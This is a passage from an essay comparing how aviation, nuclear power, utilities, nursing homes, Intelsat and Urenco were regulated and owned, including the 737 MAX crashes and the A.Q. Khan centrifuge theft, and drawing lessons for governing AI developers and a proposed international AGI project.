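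Boeing and the FAA both sent pilots advice within days, but neither named MCAS. The FAA had named it in a draft, then deleted the name. In December 2018 the agency estimated that, without a repair, the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, which the company aimed to finish by 12 April 2019.

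There was some logic to this, since the estimated fifteen crashes over several decades came to about one every two or three years, and the repair seemed only months away. But the FAA was accepting the risk for passengers who knew nothing about it. A year later, its head of aviation safety told the House committee that he was not familiar with the details of the estimate.

On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX leaving Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March, 135 days after the first crash. The grounding lasted 20 months. According to Boeing, MCAS now works only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than pilots can counter with the control column.

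Indonesia's investigators criticized the design and certification of MCAS, but also blamed Lion Air's maintenance, its pilots and a Florida company that had supplied a component, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). They listed nine contributing factors. Ethiopia's investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause of the Ethiopian Airlines crash. The NTSB (2023), America's independent accident investigator, complained that the Ethiopians had paid too little attention to human performance. Ethiopia's government owns the airline, so it had a reason to play down any mistakes by the crew, while the American investigators came from the country that had built and certified the plane. Neither side disputed that MCAS helped to cause the crash.

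### Law, prosecution and compensation

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, and it gives the agency a say over who becomes a representative. The FAA must also check a company's assumptions about pilots before delegating decisions on critical systems. The Senate Commerce Committee credits whistleblowers at the FAA and in industry with informing its work on aviation safety. The Act also set a deadline after which new aircraft would need a modern system for alerting the crew to faults. The 737 lacks such a system, but in 2022 Congress exempted the remaining MAX models in exchange for other safety features. The inspector general still lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including one on adding new technology to old designs.

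The Justice Department charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the United States, because two employees had misled the FAA about MCAS. Boeing admitted responsibility and avoided a trial by agreeing to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to its airline customers, and to improve its compliance. A jury acquitted the chief technical pilot, the only person prosecuted. In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but the judge rejected the plea agreement.

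A second agreement followed in May 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Boeing would pay or invest another $1.1 billion and choose its own compliance consultant instead of answering to an independent monitor. Part of the money would go toward Boeing's own safety and quality measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the judge found the families' objections compelling but said he could not block the dismissal.

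The families appealed, and the Fifth Circuit ruled against them in March 2026 in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026). The court held that prosecutors had respected the families' rights in 2025, and that it had no power to review whether dropping the case was in the public interest. It also dismissed their challenge to the 2021 deal, which prosecutors had negotiated without consulting them, because that deal no longer bound anyone. In 2023 the same court had called that challenge premature. The families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, calls this a bait-and-switch in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026). The court refused to rehear the case in May 2026, according to Curley's *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case* (2026).

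Civil courts have done more for individual families. In August 2026 a federal jury awarded $29 million to relatives of a United Nations engineer killed in a Boeing crash in Ethiopia, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

The grounding cost Boeing far more than the criminal case did. By January 2020 it expected the crisis to cost more than $18 billion, over 40 times what it could have owed Southwest for simulator training. Avoiding the training was a terrible deal even for shareholders. The most likely explanation is that senior managers did not understand the risk they were taking, and larger fines would do little to correct that.

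### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, two days before Boeing's first agreement with prosecutors was due to expire, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 soon after takeoff. A door plug is a panel that covers an unused exit. Nobody died, but passengers have filed more than a dozen lawsuits, according to Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the panel during a repair and closed it without the four bolts that should have held it.

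In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at that factory, wrote to the head of the 737 programme to warn that schedule pressure was harming quality. He later testified that when he said the military would stop production over such problems, his boss replied that the military was not a profit-making organization. Pierson's testimony is the only evidence of that reply. His warning closely fits the missing bolts, but it did not predict the crashes, because it was not about MCAS.

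The accident only partly tests the 2020 law, because the law dealt mainly with how the FAA approves designs and this was a manufacturing failure. The FAA did react much faster, grounding 171 similar planes the next day and then limiting how many Boeing could build. But five years after the Lion Air crash, neither Boeing's inspectors nor the FAA's had caught a panel without bolts. In September 2025 the agency began letting Boeing certify some finished MAX aircraft again, in alternate weeks.

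### Why flying is still so safe

Arnold Barnett of MIT and a colleague calculated that air passengers worldwide faced a risk of about one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 and one per 13.7 million in 2018–22, a period that includes both MAX crashes. Companies built nearly all of the aircraft, though France, Germany and Spain together own about a quarter of Airbus. The FAA also relied on manufacturers' employees for much of that time, so delegation can work well. Anyone who cites the MAX as evidence against private development has to explain this record too.

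Part of the explanation is that aviation does not depend on certification alone. Airlines and manufacturers have to report many kinds of failure. When a plane crashes, international rules put the country where it happened in charge of the investigation and let other countries take part. Australia appointed a representative to the Lion Air inquiry under these rules, as ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain* records. Investigators publish their findings, and regulators in other countries can act on them.

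Several of these protections failed with the MAX. Certification failed first, and other countries accepted the FAA's mistake because they usually rely heavily on its judgement. Reporting failed too. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that a cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. It planned, with a representative's consent, to fix the alert in 2020, and told neither the FAA nor the airlines about the fault until after the Lion Air crash. The FAA then had strong evidence that the plane was dangerous but left it in service.

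Independent investigators and foreign regulators did better than delegated certification. Investigators traced both crashes to the same software, and other governments grounded the MAX before the United States did. A government could copy delegated certification for AI fairly quickly, because the companies already employ the people who would do it. Independent investigators would take longer to train, and a foreign regulator would find it harder to block a model available over the internet than to ban an aircraft from its airports.

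## Power plants, water systems and nursing homes under different owners

Nobody can tell from Boeing's record whether a state-owned aircraft maker would have done better, because the United States has none to compare it with. Researchers have compared power plants, water systems and nursing homes under different owners, but none of their studies measures security.

### Public and private polluters

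In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), Konisky and Teodoro asked whether American public bodies obey environmental law as well as companies do. For air pollution, they followed 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. For drinking water, they used data from 2010 to 2013 on the 4,277 utilities that served at least 10,000 people, almost nine in ten of them government-owned. Their regressions adjusted for state, year, the type or size of facility, its past violations, and the county's income and ethnic make-up.

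Public power plants and hospitals were about one percentage point more likely than private ones to break clean air rules in a given year, or 9 per cent more likely in relative terms. They were also about one point, or 20 per cent, more likely to be in the most serious category of violator. Public water utilities had 14 per cent more health violations, such as too much of a contaminant, and 29 per cent more failures to test the water or report the results properly. These gaps are small in absolute terms. For each water utility, they amount to one extra health violation every fifty years and one extra monitoring failure every five or six.

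The monitoring failures are better evidence about ownership than the health violations, because a missed test is usually the managers' fault, while a dirty river can cause a health violation under any owner.

The evidence on punishment is weaker. Regulators were about 20 per cent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that had broken the rules than a private one, but the difference almost disappeared when Konisky and Teodoro counted every kind of sanction. Regulators took formal action against public water utilities slightly less often, but that gap was not statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro still treat it as support for their argument because they had data on nearly every violation rather than a sample. That is not a good reason, since chance also affects which violators a regulator pursues in any given year.

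Other differences between the owners could explain some of the results. Public hospitals and utilities may be left with the customers and old equipment that companies avoid, and adjusting for county income corrects for this only crudely. When Konisky and Teodoro included all large sources of air pollution, public ones still did a little worse, but the difference was not significant. Wallsten and Kosec concluded in an earlier study of water systems that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro say that study's own figures show several differences.

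### When the offender is another government

Regulation usually works by making violations expensive, and Konisky and Teodoro argue that this is harder when the violator is a public body. A private utility can often pass the cost of a new filter on to its customers, while a city has to persuade politicians to raise water bills. If the regulator fines the city, the residents pay, and they are the people the regulator is trying to protect. The regulator also can't credibly threaten to close the only water supplier in town, just as the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't shut down the US Navy.

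Public bodies also have political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned power company, lost in court when it tried to finish the Tellico Dam despite the Endangered Species Act. Congress then exempted the dam. James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, whom Konisky and Teodoro quote, concluded in 1977 that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". They suggested that people who want more regulation might do better to leave management in private hands.

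If they are right, a government that took over an AI laboratory would also lose much of its power to discipline the laboratory. In an extreme case, the federal weapons plants answered for decades on safety mainly to the agency that wanted the bombs. Davies and Probst found in *Regulating Government* that public bodies made up two-thirds of the major facilities in serious breach of the Clean Water Act. But governments own most of the country's sewage works, so that figure is less damning than it sounds.

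A government can improve the performance of its facilities without selling them. Konisky mentions stronger incentives and practical help as alternatives in Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). Some Indian states moved their power plants from public electricity boards to separate state-owned companies. Forced outages at their coal plants fell by 25 per cent, according to research summarized in Benson's *Unbundling the Atom* (2019).

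### Reactors that had to compete

For decades, regulators set American power companies' prices to cover their costs plus a return on investment. A company whose reactor was idle could run a more expensive plant and recover the extra cost from customers. Between 1999 and 2007, after several states opened their electricity markets, independent producers bought 48 of the country's 103 reactors and began selling power at market prices. Most of the sellers were also investor-owned, so the sales are evidence about how strong the profit motive should be, not about whether the state should own reactors.

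Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, compared nuclear reactors that were sold with those that were not, using forty years of monthly output data. Sale and consolidation were associated with a 10 per cent improvement in operating performance, worth about $2.5 billion a year, mainly because outages became shorter. However, seven of the ten reactors that had been shut for at least a year between 1996 and 1998 were later sold, and they might have recovered under any owner. In a 2011 draft, Davis and Wolfram reported similar results when they excluded these reactors.

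Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, made the same kind of comparison and found that safety improved after the sales. The sold plants had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, lower worker radiation doses and fewer "initiating events", which are unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction. Hausman notes that the estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

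The improvement may not be real. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the research on initiating events and found a much smaller effect, which was not statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. (Hausman published a reply in the same journal.) Lei and Tsai's result weakens the case that safety improved, but it does not show that safety got worse. In their draft, Davis and Wolfram found somewhat fewer automatic emergency shutdowns at the sold reactors, and could rule out an increase of more than about 5 per cent.

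All of this evidence concerns small failures. If the sales had raised the risk of a meltdown tenfold, from one in 10,000 per reactor each year to one in 1,000, the 48 reactors would still have had about a 62 per cent chance (0.999⁴⁸⁰) of running for ten years without one. Hausman assumes that plants with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a catastrophe, which is plausible, but the data can't confirm it.

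### Nursing homes bought with borrowed money

A private equity fund typically buys a company largely with debt that the company must repay, then sells it within three to seven years. The fund's managers keep about a fifth of the profit, so they have an unusually strong reason to raise it quickly. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2024) examines what happened when such funds bought American nursing homes. It covers 1,674 purchases among roughly 12,400 homes and uses records of 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. All the homes in the comparison were run for profit, so the study shows how one kind of private owner compares with another but doesn't cover public or charitable homes.

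A simple comparison of death rates before and after the purchases showed a rise of 0.3 percentage points, or about 2 per cent. But the homes also began admitting healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues used the distance between patients and nursing homes. People tend to choose a nearby home, so a patient who lives slightly closer to a private equity home is more likely to enter one, for reasons unconnected with health. Comparing patients on this basis, they found that private equity ownership raised the chance of dying during the stay or in the next 90 days by about two percentage points, or 11 per cent. They calculate that this meant about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years.

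The larger estimate holds only if living near such a home affects patients' survival solely by making them more likely to go there. Patients who lived nearer and farther away were alike in age, sex and recorded illness, but they may have differed in ways the records don't show. The funds favoured large urban homes with poor ratings, but Gupta and colleagues compared each home with its own past and found no sign that the homes were already getting worse before the sale. An earlier study of five chains in Ohio found little decline in quality, though it looked at long-term residents and didn't examine deaths.

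After a nursing home was bought, nursing assistants and practical nurses, who do most of the daily care, spent about 3 per cent less time per patient, while registered nurses spent about 10 per cent more. Managers may have valued registered nurses' skills. Or they may have cut the staff that the government watched less closely, since Medicare checks whether a home has enough registered nurses. If the second explanation is right, judging an AI company on a fixed list of safety tests could cause a similar problem, because the company could improve its scores while neglecting whatever the list omits.

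### Who pays for a mistake

Reactor sales and private equity purchases of nursing homes both strengthened the profit motive, but patients died more often after the purchases, while the reactors became no less safe on any available measure. The main reason is probably who bore the losses from poor work. A typical nuclear plant makes about $120,000 in profit per hour of operation, according to Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*. A safety problem that shuts the plant for a day therefore costs its owner almost $3 million before any repairs, so careful maintenance pays for itself, at least when it prevents common faults.

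A nursing home gets the same daily rate from Medicare whether its care is good or bad. Families struggle to judge quality, and Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that patients hardly respond to published ratings. An owner can therefore cut spending on care without losing much income, and Hart and colleagues expect private owners to make such cuts when a contract can't specify quality. Competition may help a little, since Gupta and colleagues cite another study in which private equity owners increased nursing hours where homes had many rivals and cut them where homes had few.

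Public water managers have little to gain from running a system either carefully or carelessly. They cannot keep the money saved by skipping a test, so greed is a poor explanation for their violations, but they also have less to fear from the regulator than private managers do.

An AI company is like the reactor owner when its service fails, but not when its model helps someone harm a stranger. Hausman adds two warnings that apply beyond nuclear power. Limited liability gives even a well-run company too little reason to prevent a catastrophe, so the good results depend on a regulator that can shut a plant. An owner expecting to close a plant soon may also stop paying for repairs because it has few future profits to protect, and an AI laboratory running out of money could reason the same way.

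### Three Mile Island and the inspectors from next door

Early on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a privately owned nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. The operators thought the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, so little radiation reached the public. Eighteen months earlier, the same thing had begun to happen at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, but the reactor was at low power and its operators recovered in time. Nobody gave the crew at Three Mile Island a clear warning about the incident.

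Utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) traces INPO to a recommendation by the commission that President Carter appointed after the accident. INPO collects reports of equipment failures and mistakes and circulates the lessons. Roughly every two years, it also sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other companies. The team watches crews at work, examines maintenance and training, and grades the plant.

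INPO has no legal power to punish anyone, but it has had other ways to apply pressure. It keeps its grades from the public but announces them to the industry's chief executives at a yearly meeting, which embarrasses the head of a badly run plant in front of people who understand what the grade means. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that insurers also use INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. The blogger Devanney, a harsh critic of the federal regulator, says that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. He thinks the industry acted because the Price-Anderson Act makes all other reactor owners contribute when the damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance.

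INPO has the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which can close a plant. The two worked together at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, though not by design. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's leaders that their reform plans were inadequate, and the president and the chief executive soon left.

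Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, the government regulator, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". American plants have not had a meltdown since 1979, and their reliability has improved greatly. But every US utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after the 1979 meltdown.

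INPO has also missed problems. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years without causing the sort of event that Hausman counted. The NRC had wanted an earlier inspection but had let the company wait. In a 2004 report, the GAO called on the NRC to deal with the underlying problems more aggressively.

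In 2010 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a model for offshore drilling. Bill Reilly, the commission's co-chairman, said any such body would add to strong federal regulation, Claims Journal reported. Wolak and Taylor, who look to INPO for lessons about regulating banks, think nuclear safety rules may need to change now that so many plants compete for profit.

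The arrangement is already under strain. Camacho found that by April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new kinds of reactor had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, or that it was too early to decide. Meanwhile, the NRC plans to inspect existing plants less often, partly because it trusts the industry's safety culture. That trust may be deserved, but the industry built that culture under close NRC supervision.

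AI companies could copy INPO's inspections more easily than the reasons utilities had for taking them seriously. When INPO began, most utilities had a local monopoly and lost no customers by sharing what they knew, while an accident at one plant could close all the others. AI companies compete for the same customers and might gain some when a rival has an accident. They would also be reluctant to let a competitor's engineers inspect them. A law that made frontier developers pay for one another's disasters would give them a stronger reason to allow it.

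### Chernobyl

The Soviet state built the Chernobyl plant in Ukraine, ran it and judged whether it was safe. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar but less complete double role in the United States. On the night of 25–26 April 1986, Chernobyl's staff were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps during a blackout. The grid had needed the reactor's output that afternoon, so the test began about ten hours late, with a night crew that had not prepared for it. The reactor's power fell much too low, and the operators pulled out most of the control rods to raise it. They had also switched off some of the safety systems.

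When the operators finally pressed the emergency shutdown button, the graphite tips of the control rods briefly increased the reaction as they entered the core. The reactor exploded, and it had no containment building like the one at Three Mile Island. About thirty people died within months, nearly all plant workers and firefighters. In 2005 a group of UN agencies and governments estimated that up to 4,000 of the most exposed people would eventually die from the radiation, though other estimates are much higher.

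Soviet specialists had seen the danger from the control rods in tests at another plant in 1983, and a 1975 accident near Leningrad had revealed related design faults, but secrecy kept this from the operators at Chernobyl. The operators at Three Mile Island also got no warning from an earlier incident, but there the information got lost among companies and regulators. Soviet authorities waited about 36 hours to evacuate the nearby town of Pripyat, and told the public about the accident only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout.

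The American studies could not have predicted any of this. The public utilities in Konisky and Teodoro's data break the rules somewhat more often than private ones, although both face the same courts, newspapers and environmental agency. The data include no public owner that also controls the courts and the press. A nationalized AI project in a democracy would normally face more outside checks than Chernobyl did, but military secrecy could remove some of them.

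Chernobyl isn't typical of state-owned nuclear power. France has run dozens of reactors under a company that the state wholly or mostly owns, without a comparable accident. The worst nuclear disaster since Chernobyl, at Fukushima in 2011, happened at a private company's plant, and a Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed collusion between the company, its regulator and the government. Both accidents led to more inspection across borders. In 1989 nuclear operators founded a world association that sends teams to inspect its members' plants, and both state-owned and private companies belong to it.

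## Intelsat and Urenco, two international consortia

The nuclear operators' association only inspects its members' plants, whereas the members of a consortium own the technology together. Intelsat built the first worldwide satellite network, and Urenco enriches uranium. Governments considered both technologies strategic, and both businesses succeeded, but Urenco's designs helped Pakistan build a nuclear bomb.

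### A satellite network with an American majority

In the early 1960s the telephone company AT&T planned its own satellite system, which would have served mainly rich countries. The US government wanted satellites in geostationary orbit, where they stay above one point on the equator, because these needed simpler ground stations that poorer countries could afford. The government also wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, which it could hardly win by imposing a system on other countries, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.

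In 1962 Congress therefore created Comsat, a private company with a public purpose. Communications companies held half the shares and the general public held the rest, and the President appointed three of the fifteen directors. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded Intelsat under an interim agreement. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gave each member a share of the satellites in proportion to what it paid, and votes in the same proportion. Members based the shares on expected use, estimated from telephone traffic. Comsat held the American share and also managed the system for all the members.

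The United States began with 61 per cent of the votes. (Forethought gives 60.1 per cent, but that would have fallen just below half once new members took the 17 per cent open to them, and Forethought agrees that the American share could not fall below half.) Comsat could win an ordinary vote alone. On fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and Comsat's own pay, it also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 per cent of the votes. If the committee could not agree on certain urgent matters within 60 days, support from members with 8.5 per cent was enough. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these urgent decisions but not block them.

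Forethought reports that members made most decisions unanimously. This may mean that the allies had real influence, or that they saw little point in voting against a partner with a majority of the votes.

Members could use inventions from Intelsat's contracts without paying royalties. But the agreement excluded rockets, which can also carry warheads, so the United States shared the satellites while keeping the more dangerous rocket technology to itself.

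### Late deliveries, rivals and privatization

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and covered the whole world in 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. Forethought calls this proof that a joint project can build an important technology and achieve its aims. The result was good, but the 1964 agreement had aimed for basic global coverage in late 1967. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the consortium existed, so the early launch is partly evidence of what one well-funded American company could do.

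Intelsat's founders wanted a single global satellite system, and the US government protected it by restricting access to American rockets. A 1965 presidential memorandum barred other communications satellites from launching in the United States. When France and Germany needed an American rocket for their Symphonie satellite, which flew in 1974, the US government insisted that they use the satellite only for experiments. That helped persuade the Europeans to build their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

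The Europeans had accepted the interim terms partly because the agreement provided for a renegotiation. Everyone expected the American lead to shrink by then, which would improve Europe's position. The permanent agreement came into force three years after the original target, on 12 February 1973, according to the UN Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"*. It capped the American vote at 40 per cent, took management away from Comsat by 1979, and let members set up separate systems if they followed a procedure.

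By 1983 Intelsat had 109 members, but it was about to lose its near-monopoly. European and Arab regional systems competed with it in the 1980s, President Reagan let American companies compete too in 1984, and the first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988. Intelsat had to cut its prices on busy routes, and because its rules banned price discrimination, it had to cut them in poor countries too. After the Cold War, rich members saw less reason to support low prices there. A private company could also compete without getting more than 140 governments to agree. In 2000 the US Congress passed a law that would restrict Intelsat's American business unless it privatized, which it did in July 2001.

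A small intergovernmental body remained to check that poorer countries kept their service. Private equity funds bought the company, which filed for bankruptcy in 2020 with nearly $15 billion of debt and now belongs to SES, a former rival.

A telephone satellite can't do much harm, so we can learn almost nothing about safety from Intelsat's record. Its voting rules are more useful evidence, because a dominant country accepted them when it could have gone ahead alone.

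### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) uses these terms as a template. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four matter to the supply of advanced chips. Taiwan could join only later, despite its chip industry, because the proposal aims to leave room for China.

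| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | Forethought's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| American votes | 61% | At most 40% | 52% |
| Important decisions | US votes plus 12.5%, or sometimes 8.5% | Two-thirds of votes from at least four board members, or all but three of the board | Two-thirds of votes and two-thirds of founders |
| Technical work | Contractors, under Comsat | Contractors, under Intelsat's own staff after 1979 | One or more AI companies under contract |
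| Work outside the project | No separate systems | Separate systems after a set procedure | No frontier training without approval |

The US government would make most day-to-day decisions, but not those about which values to train into the model, when to deploy it or whether to release its weights. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder would have a switch to shut down the data centres. The weights would stay encrypted, with part of the key kept in each founding country, and could be decrypted only if two-thirds of the founders agreed. Other countries could buy shares and votes. Countries that stayed outside and did no frontier training of their own would receive some of the profits, cheap access to the models and a promise that nobody would use AI to undermine their sovereignty.

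This is a stronger check than in Belfield's allied partnership, where the United States would consult its allies but give them no vote. Its strength depends on how the project counts votes. The other founders would together hold 15 per cent of the shares, and 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing. Companies could buy some of the remaining 23 per cent, but their shares would carry no votes. If the project counted only voting shares, the United States could hold 52 out of 77, or 67.5 per cent, and reach the two-thirds majority alone. The allies would then depend on the rule that six of the nine founders must also agree, which the draft treaty at the end of the proposal omits.

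Forethought acknowledges other weaknesses. Including more countries would add bureaucracy, which could let a rival overtake the project or lead to incompetent decisions about dangerous systems. It would also give more people access to secrets. A single project would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would, and its founders would represent only a small part of humanity. In footnotes to the newsletter version of *An international project to develop AGI*, the author concedes that the United States might plausibly refuse to let its allies switch off its data centres, and reports having become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the work as unfinished research that Forethought does not plan to continue.

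The analogy with Intelsat is also weakest on the point that matters most to the allies, which is whether the United States would agree to renegotiate its control. Washington gave up its majority in 1973, after its technical lead had shrunk over the previous decade. Forethought notes that an American lead in AI might grow instead, which would make the United States less willing to promise a renegotiation. The government also controlled the rockets in the 1960s, whereas companies own nearly all the AI chips. However, the United States needs Dutch machines to make advanced chips, which gives the allies an advantage they lacked in 1964.

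### A metallurgist at the subcontractor

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and a modern bomb needs about 90. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving a little more uranium-235 near the centre. A plant repeats the process in many centrifuges. The same centrifuges can make fuel or bomb material, which makes their design a target for theft.

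Until 1970, the United States and the Soviet Union did most of the world's enrichment, according to Bannink's *URENCO 1970‒2020*. In March 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together, and they founded Urenco the next year. A joint committee of the three governments supervises security and exports. Each government has one vote, and decisions must be unanimous.

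Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven. Carnegie Endowment (2005) records that in May 1972 he joined FDO, an Amsterdam engineering firm that worked for Urenco's Dutch partner. *Part 1* (2021) of an online series about Khan summarizes a British government file on his work there. He spent 16 days translating details of a German centrifuge, and several more days in a part of the Almelo site called the "brain box". Colleagues saw him carrying a notepad in the production area. FDO let him take documents home, where his wife helped translate them.

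The file contradicts itself about Khan's security clearance. One passage says he was cleared only for "restricted" papers and saw secret ones because of a misunderstanding, while another says he was cleared for secret work. Either way, anyone from outside the three countries needed the joint committee's approval, and nobody asked for it. The Dutch security officer who should have asked had to retire. The vetting was designed to protect state secrets in general, not to judge whether someone's home country might want a bomb. The file contains no sign that Khan arrived as a spy. India's first nuclear test in May 1974 may have given him a motive, but nobody reviewed his position afterwards.

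### The photographer's warnings

In mid-1975 Khan asked Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. According to the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), an inquiry into whether the state had harmed Veerman, he telephoned FDO's parent company anonymously that year and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. When nothing happened, he called again. The ministry could not establish whether he gave Khan's name.

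FDO took Khan off centrifuge work in 1975, so somebody had become suspicious, but he kept his job and his freedom. He left for Pakistan that December, supposedly on holiday. Veerman gave managers and a security service officer a detailed account only in September 1976. In the summer of 1977 he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked for photographs of secret material, and he later told the security service that a director had suggested burning it. FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman in October 1977, and he lost his job in July 1978.

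The national ombudsman ruled in 1986 that Veerman's dismissal was not directly linked to his giving information to the security service. But in July 2020 the Dutch whistleblowing authority found it plausible that he had lost his job for reporting wrongdoing, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Raak (SP)* (2020), a minister's answers to parliamentary questions. Both findings may be right, because he had reported to his employer as well as to the state.

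Ruud Lubbers, who was economics minister in 1975 and later prime minister, gave another explanation for the failure to stop Khan. He said the CIA had asked the Dutch to let Khan go so that it could follow him, according to Dawn's *Dutch let Khan go at CIA's request*. In a January 2006 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, one member recalled that the justice minister had answered that he knew of no source supporting this. The criminal file on Khan had disappeared by then, so the claim is hard to check.

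From Pakistan, Khan kept asking Urenco's staff and suppliers for help. A Dutch company exported thousands of hard steel tubes suitable for centrifuges. The number is 6,200 in the British file, while *The Khan Affair* (1980), by the US Embassy in The Hague, cites a Dutch figure of 6,500. The Dutch government did not investigate fully until 1979. According to Hansard (1980), the official record of Parliament, a British member of parliament complained that the Dutch had known about the breach for four years before telling London. The prime minister neither confirmed nor denied this, because the Dutch had given her their report in confidence.

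### From Almelo to Libya

Nobody knows exactly what Khan took. A Dutch minister told parliament in 2006 that it was probably knowledge of Urenco's suppliers and contacts with them, rather than blueprints. A 2005 radio investigation, which Kernenergie in Nederland (2005) reproduces, concluded from the secret 1979 inquiry that he had obtained much more advanced designs than the public knew. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* supports that conclusion, reporting that the first centrifuges Libya bought, in 1997, resembled Urenco's first model. This doesn't prove that Khan took drawings, since he could have worked from notes, but a list of suppliers would not have been enough to reproduce the design.

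Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, Khan confessed in February 2004 to selling nuclear technology to North Korea, Libya and Iran between 1986 and 1993. Libya's purchases in 1997 suggest that his confession was incomplete. A single theft from a subcontractor had helped Pakistan build a bomb and led to the spread of the technology to three other countries.

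Nobody went to prison for the theft. A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in 1983, but an appeal court quashed the verdict because of procedural errors, and prosecutors did not try him again, Dawn reported. The government had ordered a serious inquiry, but gave parliament only an adapted version of the report in 1980. The Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005) became public 26 years after its completion, at parliament's request. Officials had some reason for the delay, because the report named suppliers and components that would have helped the next buyer, but the secrecy also protected the officials who had made the mistakes.

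### Urenco's success and USEC's bankruptcy

The theft did little damage to Urenco's business. Carnegie Endowment (2013) found that Urenco had nearly 30 per cent of the world enrichment market by the end of 2012. It had a plant in each founding country and had opened another in New Mexico in 2010. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities share the rest. Bannink, writing for an anti-nuclear foundation in 2020, described overcapacity and a shrinking order book. Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western utilities have sought non-Russian suppliers, and Urenco has been expanding again.

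Urenco's American counterpart, USEC, began as part of the government's enrichment programme. Congress turned the programme into a state corporation in 1992 and sold it in 1998 for about $1.9 billion. USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 and emerged that September as Centrus Energy.

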